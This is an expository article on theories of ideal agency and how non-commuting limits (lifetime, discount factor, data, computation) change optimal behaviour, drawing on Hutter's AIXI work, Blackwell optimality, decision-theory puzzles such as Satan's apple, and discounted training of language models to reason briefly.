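# When the order of limits matters in theories of agency: patience, time, data, computing power and correct models

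## How two limits can disagree in the theory of agents

Theories of ideal agency describe how a decision maker would act with resources that no real one has: endless life, near-perfect patience, unlimited observations or computing power, or a list of hypotheses that is sure to contain the truth. The subject draws on decision theory, statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn to act from rewards. Its results are usually limits, which describe what the agent's earnings or choices approach as some quantity, such as its lifetime or the amount of data it has seen, grows without bound.

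Often two such quantities matter at once. An agent can be both very patient and very well informed, and its score may depend on which quantity goes to its limit first. The results from both orders can be mathematically correct and still favour different behaviour.

### Acting in a known environment

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, here a number between 0 and 1. The history h is everything that has happened so far. The environment μ gives the probability μ(oₜ, rₜ | h, aₜ) of each response, which in general may depend on the whole history. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of taking action a after history h.

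Each morning, a commuter with an unreliable bicycle rides it, walks, or takes it to a repair shop. Riding gives a reward of 1 but breaks the bicycle with probability 0.1. Walking gives a reward of 0.2. Repair gives a reward of 0, and the bicycle works the next morning. The observation is the state of the bicycle that evening. One policy is to ride when the bicycle works and repair it when it is broken.

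The value of a policy is the total reward it is expected to earn in the future. Infinite sums of rewards usually diverge, so the definition needs a cut-off. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from a finite lifetime of m steps, which makes the value the expectation of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ. For a commuter with a contract for m days, the best action then depends on how many days are left. If the bicycle is broken and two days are left, repairing it and then riding earns 0 + 1, while walking both days earns 0.4. On the last day, walking is better because it earns 0.2 and repairing earns 0.

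The usual alternative is a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the discounted return from step t as

Rₜ = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …),

where the factor 1 − γ in front keeps the return between 0 and 1. The value V(π, μ, h) is then the expected return of policy π in environment μ after history h. Hutter reads γ as a chance of survival. If the commuter has one chance in a hundred of losing the job on any given day, γ is 0.99.

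A discount factor γ implies an effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that hold nearly all the weight. The weights H or more steps ahead add up to γᴴ, so the horizon is the smallest H for which γᴴ is no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the commuter at γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 299 days. At γ = 0.999 it is 2,995 days. Many papers, including *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023), use the simpler figure 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 days for the commuter and covers about 63% of the weight. On either definition, the horizon grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

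The classical result that new theories of agency usually have to recover concerns a known Markov decision process. In such a process the reward and the next state s′ depend only on the current state s and the action a, and the agent knows the probabilities P(s′ | s, a). Bellman's equation then determines the best attainable value V∗(s) of every state:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ], where the sum is over all s′.

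The best value today is today's reward plus the discounted best value of tomorrow, under an action that makes this total largest. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (2023) restates the standard results that, for finite processes, this equation has exactly one solution and an agent can attain it by always taking the same action in the same state.

For the commuter the states are "works" and "broken". At γ = 0.9 the equation becomes

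V∗(works) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V∗(works) + 0.1 V∗(broken)]

V∗(broken) = the larger of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 V∗(broken), for walking, and 0.9 V∗(works), for repair.

Its solution is V∗(works) ≈ 0.917 and V∗(broken) ≈ 0.826, and the best action when the bicycle is broken is to repair it. A very impatient commuter would walk, but repair becomes the best action at γ ≈ 0.204 and remains so for all larger γ up to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) traces this result to the fact that there are only finitely many candidate policies that always take the same action in the same state. Growing patience can therefore cause trouble only in a richer setting than the commuter's.

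### Acting in an unknown environment

An agent that does not know its environment needs a set of candidate environments, called the hypothesis class M, and a prior that gives each environment ν in M a weight w(ν) > 0, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted average of the candidates is the mixture environment, ξ = Σ w(ν) ν. Suppose the commuter gives probability 0.7 to the hypothesis that a ride breaks the bicycle one time in ten, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that it does so one time in two. After one ride without a breakdown, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.15), or about 0.81. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest value in ξ. The information an action brings adds to this value only through the reward it is expected to add later.

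The case is realizable if the true environment μ belongs to the class, which means w(μ) > 0. This condition is also called a "grain of truth", as in the title of *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). If the bicycle breaks only when it rains, and neither of the commuter's two hypotheses mentions rain, the commuter's model is misspecified. More rides will shift weight between two wrong hypotheses.

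Regret measures what ignorance costs. It is the expected reward lost, counted from the start, compared with the best policy for the true environment:

Regretₘ(π, μ) = Vₘ(best policy for μ) − Vₘ(π),

where Vₘ is the expected total reward over the first m steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also defines the maximum regret of a policy, its worst case over a whole class of models, for use when the true one is unknown. A commuter who repairs promptly gets about ten rides for each day at the shop, or 0.909 a day. One who starts with a broken bicycle and walks for five days before thinking of the shop loses about 5 × (0.909 − 0.2), or 3.5 in all. That total stays the same however long the job lasts, so the loss per day shrinks towards zero.

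Hutter defined AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent whose hypothesis class contains every environment a computer program can simulate. A program of k bits gets prior weight 2⁻ᵏ, so simpler environments get more weight. At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture, a calculation no computer can carry out exactly.

That definition doesn't specify the horizon, which Hutter calls the only significant arbitrariness in the model. A finite lifetime m needs justification, and discounting only replaces it with another time scale, 1/(1 − γ). According to Hutter, sending γ to 1 runs into the same problems as sending m to infinity. An apparent way to avoid choosing a horizon is to let both the horizon and the amount of data go to infinity.

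### Two limits of one fraction

Suppose that a trade takes n days to learn and that m days of practising it follow. The share of the time that goes to practice is

f(m, n) = m/(m + n).

If n is fixed at any value while m grows, the share tends to 1, and the limit is still 1 when n then grows. If m is fixed while n grows first, the share tends to 0, and letting m grow afterwards doesn't change that. An iterated limit is the result of taking one quantity to its limit and then the other. Here the two iterated limits are 1 and 0, which is as far apart as two shares can be.

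| | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| m = 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| m = 100,000 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.5 |

A joint limit would require f to approach one number as m and n both grow, however they are related. But along the line m = cn, for some constant c, the share is always c/(1 + c), so every value between 0 and 1 is the limit along some path. On the diagonal of the table, where m = n, the share is one half. A trade that people spend as long learning as practising has this share whether they spend ten days on each or a million.

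For a real agent, whose resources are all finite, an iterated limit is shorthand for a statement about relative sizes. Taking m to infinity first means that m is much larger than n. Hutter ranks these sizes explicitly for an agent that has inputs and outputs of about 2¹⁶ bits per step, has acted for 2²⁴ steps out of a lifetime of 2³², and could meet 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different input–output pairs. Its lifetime is long, but far too short for every possible input to occur once. A theorem that sends the lifetime to infinity while the number of possible inputs stays fixed describes the opposite situation, in which the agent has time to see each input many times.

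The share f comes within 0.01 of its limit 1 only if m is at least 99 times n, so no single m works for every n. According to the UCLA lecture notes *MATH 131BH notes* (2026), this is the usual reason the two orders disagree, and the remedy is to require uniformity. For any tolerance, there must be a value of m beyond which the function stays within that tolerance of its limit in m for all n at once. If that holds, and the limit in n exists for each m, the two iterated limits are equal. *The Moore-Osgood Theorem on Exchanging Limits* adds that the joint limit then exists as well. The sum 1/m + 1/n meets the uniformity condition because its distance from its limit in m is 1/m for every n.

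Hutter considers environments made up of independent episodes, such as one game of chess after another, each at most l steps long. Once the agent looks at least l steps ahead, looking further never changes its move. The same threshold l works at every age of the agent, so the horizon can go to infinity without harm.

### Three kinds of disagreement

In the simplest kind of disagreement, the two iterated limits of one value differ. Suppose the commuter with the broken bicycle takes d days to think of the repair shop, in a job that lasts m days. If d is less than m, the average loss per day is about 0.71 × d/m, which vanishes as m grows with d fixed. If d grows with m fixed, then once d reaches m the commuter walks every day of the job and loses the full 0.71 per day. The commuter follows the same rule in both calculations, which differ only in whether the job is long compared with the delay.

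Optimal policies can also converge to a policy that is not optimal for the limit problem. In Hutter's example, a worker may take l days of holiday after any √l consecutive days of work. A day of work has reward 0 and a day of holiday has reward 1. With a lifetime of m days, the best plan is to work for the first s days and rest for the remaining s², where s + s² = m. A worker who lives 110 days works for 10 of them and averages 0.91 a day. One who lives 10,100 days works for 100 and averages 0.99. As m grows, the average tends to 1, but the first holiday comes later and later, so on any given date every worker with a long enough life is still working. The plans therefore converge to working forever, which earns nothing. This is not optimal for an immortal worker, who could average 0.91 a day by repeating ten days of work and a hundred of rest forever.

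Swapping the limits would not have exposed the problem, because both orders give 0. Let g(s, m) be the average reward over a lifetime of m days from working s days, resting for the next s² days or until the lifetime ends, and earning nothing afterwards. If s is fixed, g falls to 0 as m grows, because the s² days of rest become a smaller and smaller share of the lifetime. If m is fixed, g is 0 once s reaches m, because no days are left for rest. But if s and m grow together along the path s + s² = m, the average approaches 1.

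*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012), a paper on infinite limits in physics, draws a distinction that describes this gap. An approximation is an inexact description of the system of interest, while an idealization is a second system whose properties supply the inexact description. A system produced by a limiting process can have unexpected or even inconsistent properties. The number 1 is a good approximation to the daily reward of long-lived workers, but the immortal worker who never rests is a bad idealization of them.

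Finally, every agent in a sequence can fall short of optimal even though the shortfall shrinks to zero along the sequence. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI learns to predict its own future returns and does not model its environment. At every step it picks an action at random with some fixed probability τ > 0, so it never stops exploring. If it has two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, it takes the worse one with probability at least τ/2 however much it has learned, so its value is at most 1 − τ/2. The shortfall is at least 0.05 for τ = 0.1 and at least 0.0005 for τ = 0.001. Kim and Lee prove that, given a grain of truth, suitable settings eventually bring the shortfall within any positive ε, which is one of several versions of eventual optimality. In the two-action example, no setting with τ > 0 brings the shortfall to zero. Setting τ = 0 does not guarantee optimality either, because the agent may then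 never retry an action it has underrated.

### Why the order matters: the correspondence requirement

Researchers want new theories of agency because the classical ones, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them, treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, able to model that environment in every detail and free of any need to reason about itself. A common test for a replacement, borrowed from physics, is that it should reproduce the old theory at least where the old theory works. *A Correspondence Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states this demand in general form. *Egan's Theorem*, another post there, gives the example of general relativity, which had to reproduce Newtonian gravity in the range where Newton's theory was known to work, though commenters on that post dispute how far even physics has met the demand. For agency, the obvious result to reproduce is Bellman's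 account of optimal action in a known Markov decision process. But an agent that starts out ignorant reaches that case only through limits, as data grow until the process is as good as known, computing power grows until the agent can solve Bellman's equation, and perhaps the discount factor γ rises towards 1. If those limits do not commute, the demand that a theory recover the classical result "in the limit" is incomplete, because two theorists could take the limits in different orders and disagree about whether the same theory passes.

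## Unlimited lifetime: the agent that postpones its reward forever

Taking a limit can cause problems even when the agent has nothing to learn and only one decision to make. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent with two actions, waiting (a) and collecting (b). The agent receives a reward only once, when it first chooses b. If it does so at step k, the reward is (k − 1)/k. This is 0 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, and the agent knows these amounts from the start.

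An agent that lives for m steps should collect its reward at the last step, because each step of delay raises the payment. Its total reward is then (m − 1)/m, which tends to 1 as m grows. An agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps waits 999 times before collecting, and at any given step every agent with a longer lifetime is still waiting. The optimal policies therefore converge to waiting forever, which Hutter summarizes as "Immortal agents are lazy", and an agent that waits forever earns 0.

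The two orders of limits give different results here, whereas both gave 0 in the example of the worker who saves up holidays. Let W(k, m) be the total reward from planning to collect at step k in a life of m steps. It is (k − 1)/k if k is at most m, and 0 otherwise. If m goes to infinity first, W becomes (k − 1)/k, which tends to 1 as k grows. If k goes to infinity first, W becomes 0 for every m, because the agent dies before it collects.

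An immortal agent has no optimal policy, because collecting at step k + 1 always beats collecting at step k and no policy earns the full 1. With finitely many actions, inputs and steps, there are only finitely many policies, so one of them must be best. Hutter began the theory behind AIXI with a finite lifetime m mainly because the limit m → ∞ might not exist. Switching from total to average reward doesn't help. A single reward adds less than 1/m to the average over m steps, so every policy, including waiting forever, has the same long-run average of 0.

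### The same choice with discounting

Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop waiting. Seen from step 1, a payment at step k is worth γᵏ⁻¹(k − 1)/k. (This leaves out the usual factor 1 − γ, which has no effect on the best k but would shrink any single payment to nothing as γ approaches 1.) Waiting from step k to step k + 1 pays if

γ × k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k, which means γ > 1 − 1/k².

At γ = 1 − 1/k² the two steps tie, so the best delay is about 1/√(1 − γ).

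| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Best step to collect | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 or 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 or 11 | 0.822 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 or 101 | 0.980 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 or 1,001 | 0.998 |

For γ near 1, the best total falls short of 1 by roughly 2√(1 − γ). Half of this is the gap between the reward and 1, and the other half is the loss from discounting during the delay. The best total therefore tends to 1 as γ approaches 1, but the agent collects later and later, and the optimal policies again converge to waiting forever. Blackwell's guarantee of one policy that is optimal for all γ near 1 does not apply, because the reward depends on the step number and the process therefore has infinitely many states.

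### Where continuity fails

Two policies count as close if they agree for a long time. "Collect at step k" and "wait forever" agree for the first k − 1 steps, so the first converges to the second as k grows. For an undiscounted immortal agent, the values of the collecting policies, (k − 1)/k, approach 1, but waiting forever is worth 0, so value is not continuous in the policy.

Any fixed γ below 1 restores continuity, because policies that agree for n steps can then differ only in later rewards, which in this example are worth at most γⁿ. But the n needed to guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 grows from 459 at γ = 0.99 to 46,050 at γ = 0.9999. No single n works for every γ below 1, so the uniformity that would allow us to swap the limits is missing.

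Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call such cases "discontinuity at infinity". Each choice in an infinite sequence seems justified, but the sequence converges to a choice whose utility is far below the limit of the utilities along the way. They point out that such agents are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look favourable but together leave the agent worse off. Suppose Hutter's agent starts with the plan of waiting forever. A trader offers to swap that plan for collecting at step 2, then for collecting at step 3, and so on, with the swaps speeding up so that infinitely many finish before the first step. If the agent pays half of what each improvement is worth, it pays 0.5 in total and ends up with its original plan of waiting forever.

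Philosophers use money pumps to argue that cyclical preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, are irrational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek study puzzles about agents whose preferences have no obvious defect, and conclude that money pump arguments are invalid if no other solution to the puzzles succeeds.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

Another idea is to look a fixed number of steps ahead and move this window forward with time, as chess programs often do. With a window of two steps, Hutter's agent at step 2 can collect 0.5 now or 0.667 at step 3, so it waits, planning to collect at step 3. But at step 3 it can collect 0.667 now or 0.75 at step 4, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, and it never collects. With a window of 100 steps, it always plans to collect 99 steps later, and still never does. Hutter accepts that a moving window can work in practice, but warns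 that it can produce agents that change their minds.

The effective horizon of an agent with a fixed γ also slides forward, but the agent's plans stay the same. As time passes, the discounted values of all future payments grow by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. An agent with γ = 0.99 that decides at step 1 to collect at step 10 still wants to do so at step 5. According to Hutter, other discount rules that depend only on the length of the delay lead to inconsistent policies. Psychologists and economists have argued that people discount inconsistently, and mind a day's delay more if it starts today than if it starts in a year.

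### Ever-better wine and Satan's apple

Philosophers reached the problem independently. John Pollock posed a version in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" keeps improving forever. The problem is when to drink it. The wine will always be better tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

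*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and so on. The man accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing. According to the paper, his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

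Hutter's agent makes a similar mistake if it waits at every step because it assumes it will collect later. But predicting its own later choices correctly would not give it a stable plan. Suppose it plans to collect at infinitely many steps, if the payment is still unclaimed when it reaches them. Then collecting at any of them is a mistake, because it would get a larger payment by waiting for the next one. If it plans to collect at only finitely many steps, or at none, then from some point on it would wait forever, when it should collect.

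Arntzenius and colleagues then construct a case in which the agent does consider its future choices. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. She is better off taking any given piece than refusing it, whatever she does about the others. In the version in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, while taking all of them is worth −9.

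Arntzenius and colleagues reply that if Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she is not rationally required to take a piece merely because taking it is better whatever else she takes. That inference holds when there are finitely many options, one of which must be best. Eve has no best option, and they advise her to take some very large finite number of pieces.

If she decides piece by piece, she can follow this advice only by binding herself irrevocably, for example to take the first million pieces and no more. Intending to stop is not enough, because after a million pieces she has as good a reason as ever to take the next. If she can't bind herself, and is certain that her present choice won't affect her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires her to take every piece. They blame the outcome on her inability to bind herself, not on any irrationality.

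The binding also has to be almost perfect. If Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her resolution, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. Slips would help Hutter's agent, however. If it intends to wait forever but collects by accident with probability 0.01 at each step, it will almost surely collect eventually, and its expected reward is about 0.95, compared with 0 if it never slips.

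Meacham rejects the excuse because it relies on the principle that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham argues that this principle is implausible and would unsettle several other debates in decision theory. Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of binding. It can mean having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan, which would save Eve. It can also mean having the willpower to carry out plans, which would not help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, since the agent could not carry out a plan whose later steps the theory forbids.

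### What the remedies cost

If γ is fixed in advance, Hutter's agent has a best policy and will stick to it. But nothing in the problem determines γ, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Hutter notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 1,000 is worth about 0.00004 at step 1, so the agent would rather have 0.0001 immediately.

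Nor can the agent safely raise γ as it gets older. At step k it prefers to wait if its current γ is above 1 − 1/k², which is 0.99 at step 10 and 0.9999 at step 100. An agent whose γ stays above this rising threshold never collects. (Discount weights attached to fixed dates can lengthen the horizon with age without making the agent inconsistent.)

The agent could instead settle for a nearly optimal policy. When no act is best, Meacham's rule permits any act whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the least upper bound, or above a very large number if there is no bound. With a margin of 0.01, Hutter's agent may collect its reward at step 100. That policy is within 0.01 of the best total for every lifetime of at least 100 steps and for every γ from 0.9999 up to 1, so it remains nearly optimal whether the agent's patience or its lifetime grows.

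However, the margin is arbitrary, and Arntzenius and colleagues think that if utility has no upper bound, one can only rank the options and cannot say which is good enough. A rule that permits collecting at step 100 also permits waiting for step 101, so an agent that applies it afresh at every step may also wait forever. To be sure of collecting, the agent must commit to a particular step or to the first reward that is good enough.

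*Against Optimality* argues that a realistic agent should give up looking for optimal plans even if its life is short. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and the first is slightly the better choice. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery is a better plan than just delivering to the first, but delivering to the first and then recharging is better still. Since the robot can almost always improve a plan by adding an unrelated errand, no plan is optimal. Pollock proposes that the agent instead compare "master plans", which combine everything it has decided to do but has not yet done. This solves the problem with errands, but the problem with the wine remains because postponing the drink by another day always improves the master plan.

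The remaining remedy restricts the agent's utility function. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to agents that assign a utility to each whole history of actions and observations. They require this utility to be continuous, which means that for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories sharing its first n steps (strictly, the least upper and greatest lower bounds) must both converge to that history's utility as n grows. Their example of a utility that fails this test is Hutter's payment without discounting. However long the agent has waited, it may still collect a payment close to 1 or never collect at all, so the bounds stay at 1 and 0.

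If utility is continuous and there are finitely many possible actions and observations, an optimal policy exists. Any sequence of policies whose values approach the least upper bound has a subsequence that agrees with a single limit policy for more and more steps, and continuity makes the value of that limit policy equal to the bound. In Hutter's example the limit policy is to wait forever, and the last step of the argument fails because utility is discontinuous there. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. If the reward for collecting were 1 no matter when the agent collected, utility would still be discontinuous at waiting forever, but collecting immediately would be optimal.

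With finitely many actions and observations, continuity also implies that for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which nothing can change the utility by more than that tolerance. The agent therefore has an effective horizon again, chosen by whoever specifies the utility. Arntzenius and colleagues would object to requiring continuity. They call limiting decision theory to avoid such puzzles a "craven line of retreat", acceptable only as a last resort. Wyeth and Hutter reply that agents must have preferences about events at finite times, because there is often no optimal policy for goals that depend only on the infinite future. Continuity excludes the long-run average reward, for instance, since two histories can be identical for a million steps and still have averages of 0 and 1.

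## Discounted and average reward as patience grows

Long-run average reward needs neither a lifetime nor a discount factor, which makes it a natural score for a perfectly patient agent. Discounted value ought to approach this average as patience grows, but patience can grow in more than one way. For an agent that earns rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, all between 0 and 1, one can take the limit of

- the average reward, (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m, as the lifetime m grows;
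- the discounted value from the start, (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …), as γ approaches 1;
- the late discounted value, (1 − γ)(rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + γ²rₖ₊₂ + …), as the age k grows and γ stays fixed.

For bounded rewards, if either the average or the discounted value from the start converges, the other converges to the same limit. The discounted value is a weighted mean of averages, with weight (1 − γ)²mγᵐ⁻¹ on the average over the first m steps. As γ approaches 1, the weight moves to ever larger m, so the discounted value approaches the limit of the average whenever that limit exists, a result that goes back to Frobenius. Hardy and Littlewood proved the harder converse for bounded rewards.

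The late discounted value behaves differently because it excludes everything before step k and covers only about one effective horizon after it. This matters for agents that learn, since their early mistakes no longer count toward the value.

### Three reward sequences

Hutter uses reward sequences of ones and zeros to separate these limits. The simplest is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, whose average tends to 1/2. Its discounted value is 1/(1 + γ) from a step with reward 1 and γ/(1 + γ) from a step with reward 0. At γ = 0.9 the value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474, so it has no limit as the starting step k grows. But the gap between the two values, (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), shrinks to 0 as γ goes to 1, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.005.

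If each run is instead one step longer than the last (one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on), the average still tends to 1/2, because the runs become short compared with everything before them. But the runs eventually outgrow any fixed effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 299 steps, a run of 299 ones begins at step 44,552, and the discounted value there is at least 0.95. When the next run of zeros begins, 299 steps later, the value is below 0.05. At γ = 0.999, a similar drop occurs around step 4.5 million.

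A higher γ only delays these swings. If k grows first, the late discounted value keeps swinging between 0 and 1, and raising γ afterwards doesn't narrow the range. If γ goes to 1 first, the value tends to 1/2 for any fixed k.

If the runs double in length (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s), even the average has no limit. It is 1/3 at the end of every run of zeros and close to 2/3 at the end of every long run of ones. By the Hardy–Littlewood theorem, the discounted value from the start has no limit either. It equals 1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ − …, which for γ near 1 swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503, so to two decimal places it appears to converge to 0.50.

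### A horizon that grows with age

The average handles the slowly lengthening runs because it covers a stretch of time that grows with the agent's age. Discounting can also cover a growing stretch if the weights depend on a reward's date instead of its delay. Let dₖ be the weight of the reward at step k, where the weights never increase and have a finite sum, and let Dₖ be the sum of the weights from step k onwards. The late discounted value at age k is then (dₖrₖ + dₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …)/Dₖ. As with a fixed γ, the agent's ranking of its remaining plans stays the same as it ages.

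Hutter compares several such discounts and defines the horizon as the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight. The last two columns give the consequences of his theorems.

| Discount | Weight dₖ | Horizon at age k | If the average has a limit, does the late value? | If the late value has a limit, does the average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of m steps | 1 up to step m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | – | – |
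| Fixed γ | γᵏ | ln 2/ln(1/γ), constant | not always | yes |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | yes | yes |
| Power (ε > 0) | 1/k^(1 + ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | yes | yes |
| Nearly harmonic | 1/(k(ln k)²) | about k² | yes | not always |

Whether one limit implies the other depends on how fast the horizon grows relative to age k. If the ratio k dₖ/Dₖ stays bounded, which roughly means that the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, and the average reward converges, then the discounted value from time k converges to the same limit as k grows. If the inverse ratio Dₖ/(k dₖ) stays bounded, which roughly means that the horizon grows at most in proportion to k, then convergence of the discounted value implies that the average converges to the same limit. Hutter shows that neither condition can be weaker. He also proves that if both limits exist, they are equal for every reward sequence and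 every discount whose weights never increase.

When every reward is one or zero, the average can converge only if runs of equal rewards become short compared with the agent's age, because a run as long as a fixed fraction of its life would shift the average. A horizon proportional to age then covers more and more runs, and the late discounted value averages over them. So for runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the quadratic discount gives a late value of 1/2.

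When rewards alternate between runs of ones and runs of zeros, each twice as long as the last, neither the average nor the value under the quadratic discount converges. The discounted value is 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − … = 2/3 at the start of a run of ones and 1/3 at the start of a run of zeros. The nearly harmonic discount puts so much more weight on the distant future that the value computed from later and later times tends to 1/2, even though the average does not converge.

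The requirement that the weights never increase is essential. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and an agent gives no weight to odd steps, its late discounted value is always 0, although the average reward is 1/2. Smoother weights can fail too. With weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k², the late value of the slowly lengthening runs converges to 1/2 − 1/π, about 0.18.

Hutter recommends quadratic discounting because it does not require choosing a time scale in advance. He suggests that people behave somewhat like this, since at age k they seldom plan more than about k years ahead. The drawback is that the agent is very short-sighted early on. At step 1, half of the total weight lies on the first reward, and the agent that could postpone its reward forever would collect only 0.5 at step 2.

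### One policy for every γ close to 1

These theorems compare two scores for a single stream of rewards. An agent chooses between streams, so it also matters whether the best choice stops changing as γ approaches 1. In a finite Markov decision process it does, by Blackwell's theorem. The value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations with γ in the coefficients, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies are therefore either equal for all γ or equal at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, their values stop crossing at some point below γ = 1, and the policy that is best just after that point remains best as γ approaches 1.

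Such a policy is Blackwell-optimal. It also has the highest possible average reward, but a policy with the highest average reward may not be Blackwell-optimal. For example, a policy that earns 0 on the first day and 1 on every later day has the same average reward as one that earns 1 every day, but its discounted reward is lower for every γ below 1.

Sometimes no single policy is best for all long lifetimes. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives an example in which the best policy for every γ close to 1 cycles between two states forever, earning 1, 0, 1, 0, …. An agent that lives for 13 steps earns 7 this way, but can earn 8 by leaving the cycle shortly before the end. The best time to leave depends on the lifetime. The extra reward is 1 however long the agent lives, so its effect on the average reward per step shrinks to zero as the lifetime grows.

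Blackwell's theorem does not establish how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest threshold such that, for every γ above it, the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Action B gives nothing immediately, 6 one step later and −8 the step after that. Without the factor 1 − γ, A is worth 1 and B is worth 6γ − 8γ². They tie at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. B is better between these values and A is better everywhere else, so the Blackwell discount factor is 1/2.

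The paper adds a third action, C, that gives a reward of 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two. C is worth less than A except at γ = 3/4, where they tie. A is still optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but solving the problem at γ = 3/4 might yield C, which is not Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. With more steps, two actions can swap rank at every discount factor in any finite list, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a policy that is best over a wide range of γ may not be optimal at higher values.

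The paper also derives an upper bound on the threshold from the number of states and the sizes of the rewards and probabilities. For the commuter with the unreliable bicycle, the bound is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³, although repairing the bicycle is the best choice from γ ≈ 0.204 onward. A discount factor that high corresponds to a time scale 1/(1 − γ) of more than 10²² days. The bound is still useful in theory because the number of digits needed to write it grows slowly enough for an algorithm to find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

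### Training language models to reason briefly

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. A common training method gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of length. They multiply that reward by γ for each token (a word or piece of a word) of reasoning. If a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful attempts take L steps on average, then for γ close to 1 its value is approximately

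p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts. If there are finitely many policies to choose from, an optimal policy for any discount factor above some threshold below 1 also has these properties.

Below the threshold, discounting can favor a faster policy that fails more often. Suppose one policy always succeeds, after three or four steps with equal probability, and another takes two steps but succeeds only 90% of the time. Their values are (γ² + γ³)/2 and 0.9γ, so the slower policy is better only if γ is above about 0.93.

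In the experiments, discounting shortened the answers of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH problems, the average length fell from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 64.6%. Another model, Phi-4, wrote about a third fewer tokens on a set of olympiad problems, but its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. On the AMC 2023 competition, its answers also became shorter, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%.

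These results fit the theorem but do not measure the threshold. The researchers tried several values of γ and kept the one that gave the shortest answers while preserving accuracy in training. When they lowered γ further for a smaller model, its answers became even shorter but less accurate.

### When the best action never settles

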